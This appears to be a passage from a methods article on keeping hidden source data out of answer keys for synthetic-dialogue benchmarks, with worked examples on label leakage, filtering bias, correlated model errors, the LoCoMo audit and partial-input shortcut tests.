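Telling the labeller to ignore what it knows is not reliable either. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models answered surveys as people who had never heard of certain products, ingredients and organisations. When asked directly, two models denied knowing the real items in all 96 questions put to each. But across five models, real items with a favourable reputation scored 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented lookalikes (psyllium husk, for example, was paired with "Psyllyer humb"). The lookalikes were not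 perfect matches, so the sound of the words may explain part of this small gap. Even so, the models' denials were poor evidence that stored knowledge did not affect their ratings.

Private or newly invented charts avoid the problem, but they can appear to have it. If the same model invents the charts and labels the calls, it may favour warfarin in both tasks. Labels and charts will then agree more often than expected, but this is a leak only if changing the chart while keeping the call the same would change the label.

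### Discarding items can undo the separation

A developer can hide every chart from the labeller and still lose the guarantee afterwards. Suppose a benchmark has 100 calls in which the patient says only "the blood thinner". Of these, 50 were written from charts that list warfarin and 50 from charts that list apixaban. The labeller should write "name not given" for every call, but it guesses, choosing each drug half the time.

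| | Label: warfarin | Label: apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| Chart lists warfarin | 25 | 25 |
| Chart lists apixaban | 25 | 25 |

At this stage the label carries no information about the chart. The developer then compares the two, assumes every mismatch is a labelling error and discards those 50 calls. This leaves the 25 calls in the top left of the table and the 25 in the bottom right. In these calls the label always matches the chart and so carries one full bit of information about it, even though every transcript has the same wording and the labeller never saw a chart. Anyone who checks the answer key against the records will now find no errors, but a system that correctly reports an unnamed blood thinner is marked wrong on every item.

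A more careful labeller does no better. If it writes "name not given" for 80 of the 100 calls and guesses in the other 20, about ten guesses will match the charts. The comparison removes all 80 correct labels and keeps the guesses that happened to match.

Other common habits have the same effect. A developer may ask the labeller to try again until its answer matches the chart, or may try several labelling models and keep the one that agrees with the charts most often. Niu and colleagues also select by agreement when they regenerate a conversation until the extracted values match the simulated customer's values. This is less dangerous if the extractor reports only what it finds in the conversation, but if it guesses, the process will keep guesses that happen to match.

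Deleting calls with suspected leaks can distort the set in the opposite direction. If an auditor removes every call whose label names the chart's drug when the speakers don't, the 50 calls left in the example are the ones where the labeller guessed wrong. Anyone who knew this could work out the chart's drug from the label, because it would always be the other one. The auditor's flags are more useful for finding out how a fact reached the labeller, so that the developer can close that path and label the whole set again.

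Filtering causes this problem when the decision to drop an item uses the label and the chart together. A developer can safely compare the chart with the transcript before labelling and drop calls that came out badly, because that decision can't depend on the label. It is also safe to drop items after comparing the label with the transcript alone, because two calls with the same wording and label then have the same chance of staying in the set, whatever their charts list.

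*EarlyDx* (Li and colleagues) uses the safe kind of filter. Its reference diagnoses come from billing records completed after the emergency visit, so some depend on facts that were not available at admission. A language model receives one diagnosis at a time, with only the information available at admission, and classifies whether that information supports the diagnosis. The benchmark excludes the 30.4% of 242,729 diagnoses that the model classified as unsupported. The filter does not check diagnoses against the later record, which would have favoured those that depended on hindsight. The remaining diagnoses are still not independent of the full record, since the people who entered them had seen more than the model, but the filter removes many that a system could not have reached.

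### Testing the boundary

Grynets and colleagues check their boundary with a program. In the first of two tests, they put a unique marker string into every protected cell of the dataset (every cell that holds part of the answer). The program then searches the requests to the judge, the logs and the tables of results for these markers. If it finds one, protected material has crossed the boundary.

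For the second test, they rewrite all the labels and run the pipeline again. The requests to the judge and its outputs must stay byte-for-byte identical. If the requests change, some part of them depends on the labels. Amini and colleagues also shuffled labels, but they did so to find out whether an effect came from the labels or from the accompanying text, so they expected their results to change.

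The boundary that Grynets and colleagues built keeps answers from a judge, while transcript-only labelling keeps the chart from the labeller. Both tests also apply here, but the transcripts have to be finished before the markers are added to the charts. Otherwise, the generator might copy a marker into the dialogue, and the labeller would see it in the transcript, which the labeller is allowed to read.

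The developer keeps the transcripts fixed, puts a different marker into every field of every chart, runs the labelling step and searches all of its inputs and outputs for the markers. The markers should be strings that could not occur by accident. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of confidentiality in consumer software that runs language models, uses a new identifier with 122 random bits for each request. The program first checks that the identifier doesn't already appear in the places to be searched. An exact match is then very strong evidence of a crossing.

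For the second test, the developer swaps the charts between calls, leaves the transcripts alone and rebuilds the labelling requests. If the boundary holds, the warfarin patient's call produces the same request when it is paired with the apixaban patient's chart. Comparing requests is better than comparing labels, because a model can answer the same request differently. GPT-4o's three runs disagreed on 6 of 247 items in Grynets and colleagues' main test set, even at the temperature setting meant to minimise random variation. If a shared context can't be avoided, the requests will differ, so the developer has to compare the answers over many repetitions. Zhang does this with twin scenes that differ only in the hidden fact, measuring whether the replies change with it.

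The swap has to include everything that an earlier step made from the chart. Suppose the generator saved a call as "warfarin-07". If the developer swaps the charts but keeps the file names, the requests will be identical and the test will pass, even though each request still contains the drug's name. The marker test also misses this, because the file was named before the markers were added. Developers can avoid the problem by treating file names as protected material or replacing them with random numbers before the tests.

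A test also covers only the code that it runs. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, was meant to hide each citation's web address so that a tool couldn't simply check whether the link worked. The software removed the address when it sent an item to a tool, but a one-off script for resuming runs read the stored files directly and skipped that step, so some prompts included the address. Using the saved predictions, Kim and colleagues counted the exposed items, at most 7 of 1,119 for any system in the main results. They now enforce the rule when an entry is constructed. Keeping the transcript in a separate file enforces the separation for a labeller in the same way.

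The two tests find some of the hidden paths and have no chance of finding others.

| Path | Marker test | Swap test | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart text in the labelling request | Finds it | Finds it | Separate file and fresh call |
| Telling file name or identifier | Only if the name is made after the markers are planted | Only if the names are made again | Random number |
| Slot list built from the chart | Only if it copies the chart's text | Finds it if the list is built again | One list for all calls |
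| Examples with answers from the charts | Only if the answers are copied again | Finds it if the answers are copied again | Examples labelled from transcripts, from other patients |
| Rules tuned on the charts | Misses it | Misses it | Separate charts for tuning |
| Record met in training | Misses it | Misses it | Private or invented charts |
| Discarding labels that disagree with the chart | Misses it | Misses it | Filters that don't compare label and chart |

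A developer who has to use public records can test whether the labeller has memorised them by altering the records before the dialogues are written. If a published case lists warfarin, the developer changes the chart to apixaban and generates a call in which the patient says only "the blood thinner". A labeller that writes "warfarin" may have memorised the case or may tend to write that drug anyway, so the test also needs cases changed from apixaban to warfarin, with calls worded the same way. If the labels match the published drug in both groups, the labeller is probably relying on memory. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the call may not keep enough of the original case for the labeller to recognise it.

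## Are labels made from the transcript alone correct?

A labeller that sees only the transcript can still misunderstand it. In MonoTODia, the labeller did not see the customer's e-mail, and its labels exactly matched the crowd workers' labels for only about a quarter of the utterances.

Some mistakes are misreadings, such as attributing the nurse's words to the patient. Others come from general knowledge, as when a model writes "warfarin" for "the blood thinner" just because that drug is well known.

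The call may also be ambiguous. Suppose the patient mentions both her medicines and then says, "I stopped taking it last week." The accurate label is that it's unclear from the call which medicine she stopped. But a labeller filling in a form may well pick one, and a system that picks the other is then marked wrong for an equally good reading.

Vague rules cause similar problems. In *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, Davis, Durieux and colleagues (2026) had nine models look for symptoms in short excerpts from simulated consultations. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, marked "cough" too often. A manual review attributed this largely to the prompt, which gave no guidance on borderline cases such as a patient bringing up sputum. Without a rule for such cases, two careful labellers can disagree without either being wrong.

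The models in the same study missed many mentions of pain even though nothing was hidden from them. GPT-4.1, the best of the nine overall, found only 62% of the excerpts in which human coders had marked pain, and the other models found between 53% and 69%. The prompts were deliberately basic and newer models would probably do better, but an answer key written this way by GPT-4.1 would have left out more than a third of those excerpts.

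### The LoCoMo audit

LoCoMo, a widely used test of long-term memory, is the best-documented case of a faulty answer key for synthetic dialogues. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. Its ten conversations average almost 600 turns each, over 27 sessions. Two copies of GPT-3.5 played the speakers, each with an invented personality and a dated list of life events. Human annotators then edited nearly 15% of the turns. The questions are about what the speakers said, did or planned.

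Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) checked the 1,540 answerable questions, excluding 446 trick questions that a system should recognise as unanswerable. It found 99 wrong answers (6.4%) in the answer key. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. In another, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives the date of the Sunday.

Penfield Labs develops a memory product, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure memory. But its findings are easy to check because it published all 99 errors, and other teams have found similar ones. *LazyMem*, a 2026 paper on another memory system, reports 19 faulty answers among 314 LoCoMo questions (6.1%), including wrong subjects and wrong dates. *Mnemosyne* (2025) describes a different fault, in which the key lists some of a speaker's character traits and the scorer rejects others that the conversations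 support equally well. These teams also build memory systems and would benefit from a more favourable key, but anyone can confirm the Saturday error by checking a calendar.

One of the 99 errors looks like source leakage. The answer in the key is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty", and the picture's caption mentions a red sports car. The car's model name appears only in a hidden field of search terms for the picture. Penfield Labs calls these the annotators' search terms, but Maharana and colleagues describe them as part of the generation process. For each picture a simulated speaker shares, the language model writes a caption and turns it into keywords, which a program uses to search the web.

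It is less clear how the name got from that field into the key. Maharana and colleagues say they took answers from the conversations as much as possible, but they don't say in their account of the question-answering task whether the question writers could see the search terms. A writer might also have recognised the car in the photograph, which the tested models received only as a caption. The search terms are the more likely source, since they include the exact model given in the key. In both cases the labeller had information that the tested models did not get.

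For the errors about Saturday and the wrong speakers, the conversation contains the right answer, and whoever wrote the key got it wrong. LoCoMo therefore has both errors from hidden data and mistakes in reading the conversation, and transcript-only labelling would have prevented only the errors from hidden data. The share of the 99 errors that comes from hidden data is unknown, because the audit's summary doesn't give a count of errors like the Ferrari one.

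LoCoMo's scoring is a separate problem. Maharana and colleagues scored answers by their word overlap with the answer key, but later evaluations often use GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers are right. Penfield Labs tested this judge with a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions. The answers were on the right topic but lacked the right details, and the judge accepted 62.81% of them. It was much better at catching specific errors, rejecting answers with a wrong name or date about 89% of the time.

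The judge's instructions probably explain much of this. The version printed in *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) tells the judge to be generous and to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". A system that finds the right conversation but none of the details can therefore score well, and correcting the answer key would not change that.

### How wrong labels change a ranking

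The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the systems under test make the same mistakes as the labeller. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong labels. System A is truly 92% accurate, and its errors are spread evenly over the items and never match a wrong label. System B is truly 88% accurate, but it repeats every one of the labeller's errors.

| System | 900 items with correct labels | 100 items with wrong labels | Score |
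|---|---|---|---|
| A, truly 92% accurate | 828 right, 828 marks | 92 right, no marks | 82.8% |
| B, truly 88% accurate | 880 right, 880 marks | None right, 100 marks | 98.0% |

B, the worse system, scores more than 15 points higher than A. A loses marks on the 92 items where it is right and the key is wrong, while B gains 100 marks for mistakes that match the key. If the labeller took the test and repeated its answers, it would score 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

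B is an extreme case, but it would still score higher than the other system if its errors overlapped far less with the labeller's. Suppose B is still 88% accurate overall, but repeats only some of the labeller's 100 errors and answers the other mislabelled items correctly. The two systems tie at 82.8% if B repeats 24 of those errors, and B scores higher if it repeats 25.

On LoCoMo, a system that answers all 1,540 questions correctly gets 93.6% if the scorer follows the key strictly. A system can score higher only if it repeats errors in the key or if the judge accepts answers that don't match the key.

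### Different models make the same mistakes

Evidence suggests that different models' mistakes are related, so we can't assume that a system like B would be rare or that a second model would catch most of the labeller's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

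Models from the same company shared more errors, but the difference was small, about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for a developer who wants two strong models to check each other.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key. With each model they used, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes counted as correct. The overstatement was often largest for models from the same company. The method also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks whenever they were right and the key was wrong. Developers who label a benchmark with one model should therefore be especially cautious about the scores of other models from the same company.

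Later work supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models outvoting better ones may explain some of that shortfall. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude also share confident wrong answers, but with only 12 shared errors, the result was not statistically significant.

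These studies used multiple-choice questions, which often include a tempting wrong option. Labellers that write free text can be wrong in many more ways, so they may give the same wrong answer less often. However, a phrase like "the blood thinner" can also lead them to the same wrong answer, because models that guess the drug from general knowledge are likely to choose the same well-known one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

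FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here FA is the rate of false agreement, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the false agreement that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra false agreement that results when the checkers make the same kinds of mistake.

Across 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The table uses invented error rates to show what those two correlations would mean for a first checker that accepts 10% of false claims, such as "the patient said she takes warfarin".

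| Second checker | False claims it accepts | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Unrelated errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |

In this example, a more accurate model from the first checker's family is slightly more useful than an unrelated model that is only as accurate as the first checker. Gorbett and colleagues found even less benefit from using a different family in practice. With one method, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. These figures come from probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, so they may not apply exactly to written labels. But the errors in the models' written answers were correlated to a similar degree.

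A second model from another family is still worth using because it is cheap to run and its disagreements show a person which labels to check. Its agreement is much weaker evidence, since when both models output "warfarin", both may have taken it from the call or both may have guessed it.

### Keeping only the difficult items

Developers often discard items that are easy for current models, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. This also raises the share of wrong labels among the remaining items, since a model that answers a mislabelled item correctly appears to fail it.

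Suppose 5% of 1,000 items have wrong labels, and models fail 80% of these 50 items and 10% of the 950 correctly labelled ones. A developer who keeps only the failed items has 40 mislabelled items and 95 correctly labelled ones, so about 30% of the new benchmark is mislabelled. *MMGist* found a similar proportion, 27.8%, among items that every model had failed.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses a filter that could catch some labelling errors. The benchmark tests whether AI agents respect requirements that a user hasn't stated, such as not deleting files that have no backup. It includes a scenario only if at least one leading model fails it, scoring 70% or less, and at least one other gets full marks. The second condition removes scenarios that are impossible to pass. In a benchmark with an answer key, it would also remove any scenario with a wrong label, unless a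 model gave the same wrong answer.

It would not remove the blood-thinner call whose expected answer is "warfarin". The careful system fails that item and the guessing system passes it, so the item meets both conditions and even looks like a good test of the difference between the two systems. Adding more models to the panel makes it more likely that at least one will repeat any given error.

How much the rule helps therefore depends on how often models share the labeller's mistakes. In the example, the rule removes all 40 wrong labels if no model repeats any of them, but none if each is repeated by at least one model. In the latter case, the rule may even increase the share of wrong labels, because it also discards sound items that are too hard for every model. If 35 of the 95 sound items are that hard, the share rises from 30% to 40%.

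Sirdeshmukh and Wetter add human review to this rule. An author first revises each scenario, then two other experts check that an agent could discover the hidden requirement and that the pass conditions are objective. All three must agree before a scenario is included. This review is especially important because their generator keeps making a scenario harder until a model fails, and a model may fail because the scenario has become unfair.

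A more direct test is whether an item can be answered at all. In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) run each question through several filters that give the checking model different material. The model must reach the expected answer when it has the question and the intended evidence, and strong models must fail when they have only the question, since otherwise they could be answering from memory.

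In the blood-thinner call, the first filter rejects the label "warfarin" if the checking model, given the transcript, outputs "name not given". The second rejects it if models output "warfarin" without the transcript, which would strongly suggest that the labeller also guessed. But if the checking model guesses "warfarin" only when its input includes the phrase "the blood thinner", the wrong label passes both filters.

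### What human labellers add

People can catch mistakes that models share if they form their own view first. A reviewer who sees "warfarin" already filled in can accept it because it seems plausible, without looking for the name in the call. Finch and colleagues corrected existing labels instead of starting from an empty form, so they may have missed some errors.

Davis and colleagues had people write the labels from scratch. Two coders separately marked 16 symptoms in each of 3,085 excerpts, and a third settled their disagreements. Before starting, the team tried its definitions on six other conversations and revised them, adding four symptoms to the original twelve.

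They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The average was 0.91, but kappa was only 0.56 for concentration problems and 0.55 for trouble drinking fluids. For symptoms this rare, a kappa of 0.55 means roughly that when one coder marked the symptom, the other did so a little more than half the time. The third coder's decision settles these disagreements, but it doesn't make a vague definition precise. A developer could clarify the definition and relabel those excerpts, or leave the symptom out of the score.

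*TWIST* (Panda, 2026) describes a more elaborate procedure, designed partly in response to the LoCoMo audit. It pairs LoCoMo's conversations with a new kind of question: would sending a draft message contradict what the recipient has said? For example, one draft wishes someone luck in a marathon after he has said he injured his knee.

GPT-4o generated about 490 such items. A program rejected items whose evidence came from the wrong speaker and alleged contradictions that lacked an exact quotation. A model then checked the rest using only the draft and the dated excerpts cited as evidence. A contradiction passed only if the excerpts stated the relevant fact in the recipient's own words and the checker didn't have to guess what a pronoun referred to. In total, 200 items passed. This process guards well against filling gaps in the evidence.

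But short excerpts can also mislead. Some test items are drafts that look contradictory and are safe. Claude correctly passed 92% of these when it had the full transcript and only 50% when it had just the cited excerpts. Checking only the excerpts shows whether they are sufficient evidence, but it can miss context elsewhere in the conversation that changes their meaning.

Two people then labelled all 200 items in random order without seeing the proposed answers. Their kappa was only 0.565. They agreed on almost all the safe drafts but on just 36 of the 74 supposed contradictions. Both independently marked 31 items as lacking sufficient evidence, and 26 of those came from two late batches that Panda had generated to reach a target number of contradictions. A reviewer who saw the proposed answers might well have approved many of these items.

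After discussing the disputed items, the annotators dropped 39, nearly all of them supposed contradictions. Agreement on the remaining 161 was 0.85. Panda points out that this figure doesn't measure how reliable the labelling was, because dropping disputed items raises agreement even if the annotators get no better at the task. The figure to compare with Davis and colleagues' 0.91 is 0.565, although judging contradictions is probably harder than spotting a cough.

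The procedure was also less independent than it could have been. Panda, whose company makes a memory system that the benchmark tests, was one of the two annotators and led their discussion. During the discussion, both annotators could see how three models had voted. A third person labelling the 161 items from scratch would give a better estimate, and Panda plans to arrange this.

In a later check, three models saw only the cited evidence and each recognised all 38 remaining contradictions, which supports those labels. The check doesn't validate the labels on the safe drafts. With the same kind of evidence, GPT-4o wrongly objected to 58% of the safe drafts that only looked contradictory, so it may be too quick to see contradictions.

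Panda also argues that models can't replace human annotators here, because Claude and Gemini agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.55 on the original 200 items. But the two human annotators reached only 0.565 on the same items. Agreement was probably low in both cases more because the items were faulty than because of who labelled them.

Hiring people does not guarantee human labels, either. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites an estimate that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks. A developer who pays crowd workers to check a model may therefore get labels produced by a second model, with many of the same mistakes.

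If labelling everything by hand is too expensive, a random sample can be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. Suppose careful readers label 200 items from the transcripts and find 12 errors in the answer key. The error rate in the whole set is then probably between 3.5% and 10%. This estimate is too imprecise to show which of two systems a few points apart is better, but it does show that ranking them on this set means little. The sample has to be random because checking only the items on which models disagree would miss the errors they share.

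### Checking labels without a trusted answer

Some checks can detect errors without a set of correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model to judge two opposite claims separately, such as "the patient named her blood thinner" and "the patient did not name her blood thinner". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. If two models accept both claims, they have made the same error.

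The method finds only contradictions. If a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, its answers are consistent, and the method can't distinguish them from correct ones. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models share errors on 10 of 100 pairs, and the method can prove only 6 of them. In their experiments with written answers, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, it proved between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. The result is a minimum for the number of shared errors, so finding no contradictions doesn't show that the labels are right.

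In Hansen's method, a model labels a text, and a model then writes new texts given only the label and sometimes a few hints about style. If the new texts are close in meaning to the original, the label has probably captured what mattered. A program measures closeness by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. It rejects the label if the original is much less similar to the new texts than the new texts are to one another.

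Two further tests guard against circular results. First, if the model writes a text from a label and then labels that text, it should choose the original label. Second, texts written from different labels should be clearly different. The blood-thinner call would probably fail the second test, making the method unsuitable, because two long calls that differ only in whether the patient says "warfarin" or "the blood thinner" have almost the same overall meaning. The method is better suited to labels that affect the whole text, such as the tone of a news article, which is the kind of label Hansen tested.

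Hansen acknowledges one error that passes every test, in which the labeller reverses the labels and the writer reverses them again, so the new text matches the original. Hansen considers this highly unlikely because the two errors would have to cancel exactly. Such a double error is easier to imagine when one model does both jobs from the same rules. Suppose the rules define urgency 1 as an emergency and 5 as routine, but the model reverses the scale. It labels a message about chest pain 5, and it writes about chest pain when asked for a message with urgency 5. All the tests pass, although the labels at both ends of the scale are wrong. A person who knew the rules would notice after reading a few labelled messages.

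## Can the dialogue itself give the answer away?

Even when the chart is hidden from the labeller, the generator still has it when writing the dialogue. With access to the answer, the generator can make it much easier to find than it would be in a real conversation. The separated design's guarantee doesn't cover this, because it only limits what a label can add to the transcript.

A dialogue can give the answer away even when every label in the test is correct. Suppose a test asks whether a patient has missed doses of her blood thinner. A real patient might ring about bleeding gums and admit to the missed tablets only when the nurse asks. A generator working from a chart that records the missed doses may have her open with "I've missed four warfarin tablets since Monday". It may also copy the chart's language, so that she calls herself "non-adherent", a word that a system can look for without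 understanding the call. If the patients who missed doses all sound anxious and the others all sound cheerful, a system can also score well by judging their tone.

A *shortcut cue* is a feature of the test text that lets a model predict the expected answer without using the skill being tested. A reviewer can notice a clinical term in a single call but has to compare many calls to notice a difference in tone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) explains that reading items by hand is not enough because people reason about examples one by one, while models can discover patterns that recur across a dataset.

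### Training a classifier on too little text

A developer can check for such patterns with a *partial-input test*. The developer removes the part of each item that a system should need to answer correctly, trains a classifier from scratch on what is left, and tests it on unseen items. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the remaining text contains a cue to the answer.

The test became well known in 2018 through work on natural-language inference, in which a system reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. A system should need both sentences to decide, but Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses of SNLI, a widely used dataset, and it labelled 67% of them correctly. Always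 choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. *HypoNLI* (2020) credits two other 2018 studies, by Poliak and colleagues and by Tsuchiya, with the same discovery.

The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the sentences. They received a premise and a label and had to invent a hypothesis to fit. For a contradiction, many used words such as "nobody" or "no". For a sentence that might or might not be true, they often added a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. The fault is in how the examples are distributed, since, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, these habits don't make any single example incorrect.

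Language models that write to a given label leave stronger cues than human writers do. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions given to the SNLI workers. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses correctly labelled between 86% and 96% of the models' sentences, compared with 72% of the human ones. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those in its training set. GPT-4's sentences were the easiest to label without the premise, but poor labelling does not explain this, because Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of its labels in a sample, slightly more than for the human-written set. Newer models may vary their wording more, but any pipeline that chooses the label first and asks for text to match can produce the same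 kind of cues.

Some of the words that gave the answer away came directly from the generator's prompt, so an example in that prompt can become a cue across the whole dataset.

In a dialogue test, the developer has to decide which text should not be enough to determine the answer. The full transcript is usually the wrong choice because it is supposed to contain the answer.

| Task | Text for the classifier | What the classifier doesn't get |
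|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the patient missed doses | Greetings and small talk | Everything about her medicines and symptoms |
| Decide whether a draft message contradicts an earlier conversation | The draft | The conversation |
| Reach a diagnosis by questioning a patient | The patient's opening complaint | The answers to the questions |

In the last case, a score above chance is not necessarily a fault, because a real patient's opening complaint also reveals a lot about the illness. In *Doctorina MedBench*, the minimal baseline was GPT-5 with a one-line instruction to make a diagnosis. It had only 167 exchanges with the simulated patient across 254 cases, an average of 0.66 per case. In at least 87 cases, then, the patient answered no questions. The baseline still got 86.61% of diagnoses right, against 91.34% for a system that averaged 11.85 exchanges. This suggests that the opening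 text often reveals the diagnosis, but the scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted if any one of the final diagnoses was correct. The gap was wider for treatment, at 37.60% against 54.46%, but the two systems differed in much more than the number of questions they asked.

### Reading the score

A high score shows that a system could use a shortcut, but not that it does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) changed the context of some items so that a model that couldn't see the context was bound to fail. Models given the full text got most of these items right, even though their training data contained cues.

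A low score is also weak evidence, because a cue may be detectable only when both halves of the text are read together. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by putting one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together identified the label, but neither did alone. A model given the full text could score 100% without any understanding, while a classifier given only one half could do no better than chance.

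They found a milder version of the problem in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. For example, the noun "camera" helped the classifier label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. One such noun looks useless to a person. In the missed-doses test, the nurse's lines and the patient's lines might likewise each seem harmless but together reveal the answer.

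Scores below chance are hard to interpret too. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two language models scored between 21% and 29% from the hypothesis alone, where random guessing would give 33.3%. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple cues. But these are F1 scores, which penalise a model for neglecting a class. On a balanced set with three labels, a model that always gave the same label would have an average F1 of about 17%, so the low scores may partly reflect models overusing one label. A classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses is a harder test, because it can learn whatever cues there are.

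Deleting the items that the classifier gets right can create new cues. If a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then predicts the other labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead. For the missed-doses test, the developer could ask for pairs of calls that have the same patient, complaint and mood and differ only in whether she took her tablets.

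### TWIST's draft messages

In TWIST, a system decides whether a draft message contradicts what its recipient said earlier. Panda ran a partial-input test on TWIST by giving a simple word-based classifier only the drafts. To keep the classifier from learning the details of a particular conversation, Panda tested it on each conversation after training it on the other nine.

Without seeing any of the conversations, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.651. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of contradictions found and the share of safe drafts passed, so guessing scores 0.5 however many items there are of each kind. The classifier found 13 of the 38 contradictions (34%), which, given its balanced accuracy, implies that it passed about 96% of the 123 safe drafts. It therefore flagged about 18 drafts in total, and 13 of them were contradictions.

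The words "heard", "decided" and "knew" were more common in the contradictory drafts, which often presented something as hearsay. Drafts averaged about 16 tokens in every class, so length did not reveal the class.

A system could get more from the drafts than the 34% figure indicates. When Panda gave language models only the drafts, Gemini flagged 3% of the contradictions, Claude 34% and GPT-4o 71%. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only about 12% of the safe drafts. Panda's explanation is that contradictory drafts tend to presume something negative, which some models treat as a sign of a contradiction. GPT-4o also wrote the drafts, so it may be especially sensitive to patterns in its own writing. All of these rates are imprecise because there were only 38 contradictions.

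The leak matters most if a benchmark reports only the share of contradictions found. The memory system made by Panda's company found 42% with access to the conversation, and GPT-4o found more without it. But the memory system raised almost no false alarms, and the draft-only models could not cite the statement that a draft contradicted. TWIST therefore also reports how often a system flags a contradiction and cites valid evidence for it. A system that relies only on style gets a zero on that measure. For the next version, Panda plans to add true drafts that sound equally negative.

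### Limits on what simulated speakers see and say

A developer can also prevent some giveaways by limiting what the simulated speakers can see. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests the language model inside telephone agents, with another model playing the caller. The caller has a private brief that gives the reason for the call and lists what the caller does and doesn't know. It has no access to the company's records or tools. A caller who could read those records might tell the agent things that the agent is supposed to look up.

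The brief also controls timing. In one scenario, a dairy cooperative rings a farmer who has no milk to sell because a cow is ill. She gives the reason only if the agent asks. Each step of her plan has a trigger and a meaning to convey, but no scripted line, and she can advance by at most one step per turn. Software rejects a turn that takes the steps out of order or contains the name of an internal data field. But the caller model reports which steps each turn has covered, so the software might miss a fact that the model reveals but doesn't report. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that habits from the caller's training affect every conversation. They recommend using the same caller for every system, which makes comparisons fairer but doesn't show whether the calls are too easy.

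The simulated patient in *Doctorina MedBench* has the complete case record, so only its instructions keep it from giving the answer away. It must answer only the question asked, volunteer nothing, and give an uncertain or negative reply if the record has no answer. This is weaker protection than withholding the diagnosis, because Zhang found that some role-playing models use facts their character should not know.

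A speaker's goal can also leak information. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates workplace discussions in which each participant holds private facts and has to obtain others by asking colleagues. Reviewers check that a participant's goal doesn't state a fact the participant is supposed to discover. In the blood-thinner call, the simulated nurse's goal should therefore be "find out which medicines she takes" and not "find out whether she still takes warfarin", which would put the drug's name into the nurse's first question.

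The four reviewers found four errors in 160 scenarios, none of which was a leak. Two pointed participants to the wrong colleague for information, and two set goals that nobody was allowed to help with. The second pair shows the opposite problem, where a developer can restrict the speakers so much that an item becomes impossible. Only one reviewer read each scenario, so the number of leaks they missed is unknown.

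Restricting what each model knows may also make the writing worse. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral to compare conversations written by a single model that knew both characters' secrets with conversations between two models that each knew only their own character's secrets. The characters written by a single model reached their goals more often, and human raters found the dialogues more natural. The paired models' dialogues were wordy and repetitive.

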